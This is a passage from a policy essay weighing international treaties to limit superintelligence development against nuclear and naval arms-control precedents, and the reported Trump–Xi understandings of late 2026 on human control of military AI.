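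The four-month notice period protects members from being overtaken by an outsider, but it gives them little warning if a member with its data centres intact decides to resume. The twelve-month period with disarmament addresses that danger, though few powerful states would accept those terms unless they were already convinced that superintelligence could destroy them.

### Does the comparison with nuclear weapons mislead?

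Critics object that AI is too unlike nuclear weapons for these precedents to help. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field and collects the main objections. These are that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than one class of weapon, that software is hard to detect, that private companies do much of the work, and that governments lack the shared view of the danger that they had after Hiroshima.

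Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, show what is unlikely to work, and make it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A freeze on AI training could raise the same suspicion in Beijing, since Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, according to an estimate Finke cites. Equal vetoes on the Executive Council might make the arrangement easier to accept.

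This defence is sound within limits, but almost any analogy would meet its standard, since Hatz counts even the discovery that a nuclear policy won't transfer as a useful lesson. The review also covers only works whose authors had already decided that the comparison was worth making. For a drafter, the useful question is whether a particular clause depends on a feature that AI lacks. A limit that inspectors check by counting large objects may transfer to chips, but not to a finished model, which anyone can copy once its developer has released it.

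Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, take a similar list of differences between AI and nuclear weapons from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Companies pursue commercial advantage and may undervalue national interests, AI is digital, and it may advance further during a negotiation than nuclear weapons did in years. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements, such as the neutron readings that distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. No instrument can yet show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

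They still favour arms control for military AI, but suggest that it may be too early for binding limits. In the meantime they recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits.

The objection about private firms is the weakest of these. The Chemical Weapons Convention already subjects private factories to declarations and inspections. A treaty might also help companies that want to slow down but fear being overtaken. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that they favoured a slower pace, though Finke reports that they doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

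A much stronger objection is that treaties may take too long to negotiate. The parties to the ABM Treaty spent almost four years deciding which missile defences it covered, and an AI limit negotiated that slowly could be obsolete before anyone signed it. Fast revision procedures help only after a treaty exists, and only if the governments that control those procedures agree.

### "Talk, but don't sign anything"

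A different objection applies to treaties but not to diplomacy. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China* a week before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The paper supports a crisis hotline, voluntary norms and discussion of military AI, but warns against any enforceable limit because the side that complied would fall behind.

R Street Institute argues that an AI treaty would be prone to two kinds of failure seen in earlier agreements, withdrawal and cheating. The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships from 1922, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave and began building freely, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union remained in the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly violated it. R Street Institute sees both risks in AI because "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage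 in the AI domain", and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks just like one that breaks it.

The biological example is weaker than it looks, because the United States had given up its biological weapons before the treaty existed. Except for battleships, money and politics had restrained the American fleet more than the naval treaty had. In March 1934, Congress was still authorising ships to bring the fleet up to its treaty limits. Japan also had to give two years' notice to end the treaty, which gave its rivals time to respond.

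The claim about tonnage is only partly right. A model's parameter count is a poor guide to its abilities, but most proposals count chips and operations, which inspectors can measure much better. The R Street Institute's case is stronger on research. A government that obeyed Article VIII could not be confident that a small team abroad was obeying it too, and the interviews and auditors that Scher and colleagues propose would only partly reassure it. This is a good reason not to rest an agreement on a research ban alone, but a weaker reason to refuse limits on large data centres.

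### What Washington and Beijing said in late 2026

Talks between the two governments have so far stayed close to what R Street Institute recommends. At a White House summit on 24 September 2026, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), but they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

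A treaty prohibiting "super intelligence" could be read in two ways. Scher and colleagues use the word for an AI able to destroy humanity, which nobody has built, so a ban in their sense would be a narrow precaution. The White House also applies it to the AI that companies already sell, and banning that would shut down an entire industry.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On the 19th, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had nevertheless reached an understanding about military AI, which he ranked among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Lawder and Chiacu's article relies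 on what Bessent said in the interview. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Bessent's words, quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), leave the scope uncertain. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first phrase would cover a missile-defence battery that fires automatically at an incoming rocket, but the second probably would not. "Involved" could mean approving each target or merely switching the system on, a distinction that delegates in Geneva had spent years trying to put into words.

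An understanding announced in an interview is easier to reach than a treaty, and it may make each side more careful. But unless the two governments write down what they meant, an official could more easily deny later that it covered a particular weapon, because there would be no text to check the denial against.

Supporters and opponents of a treaty propose similar next steps. Scher and colleagues suggest that the path to their full agreement could start with a joint declaration by the two presidents on responsible AI, including uses that both would renounce. The R Street Institute wants the two countries to build consensus on military AI without enforceable limits. A short written declaration defining "involved" and "major military actions" would fit both proposals without requiring either government to reveal how its weapons work.
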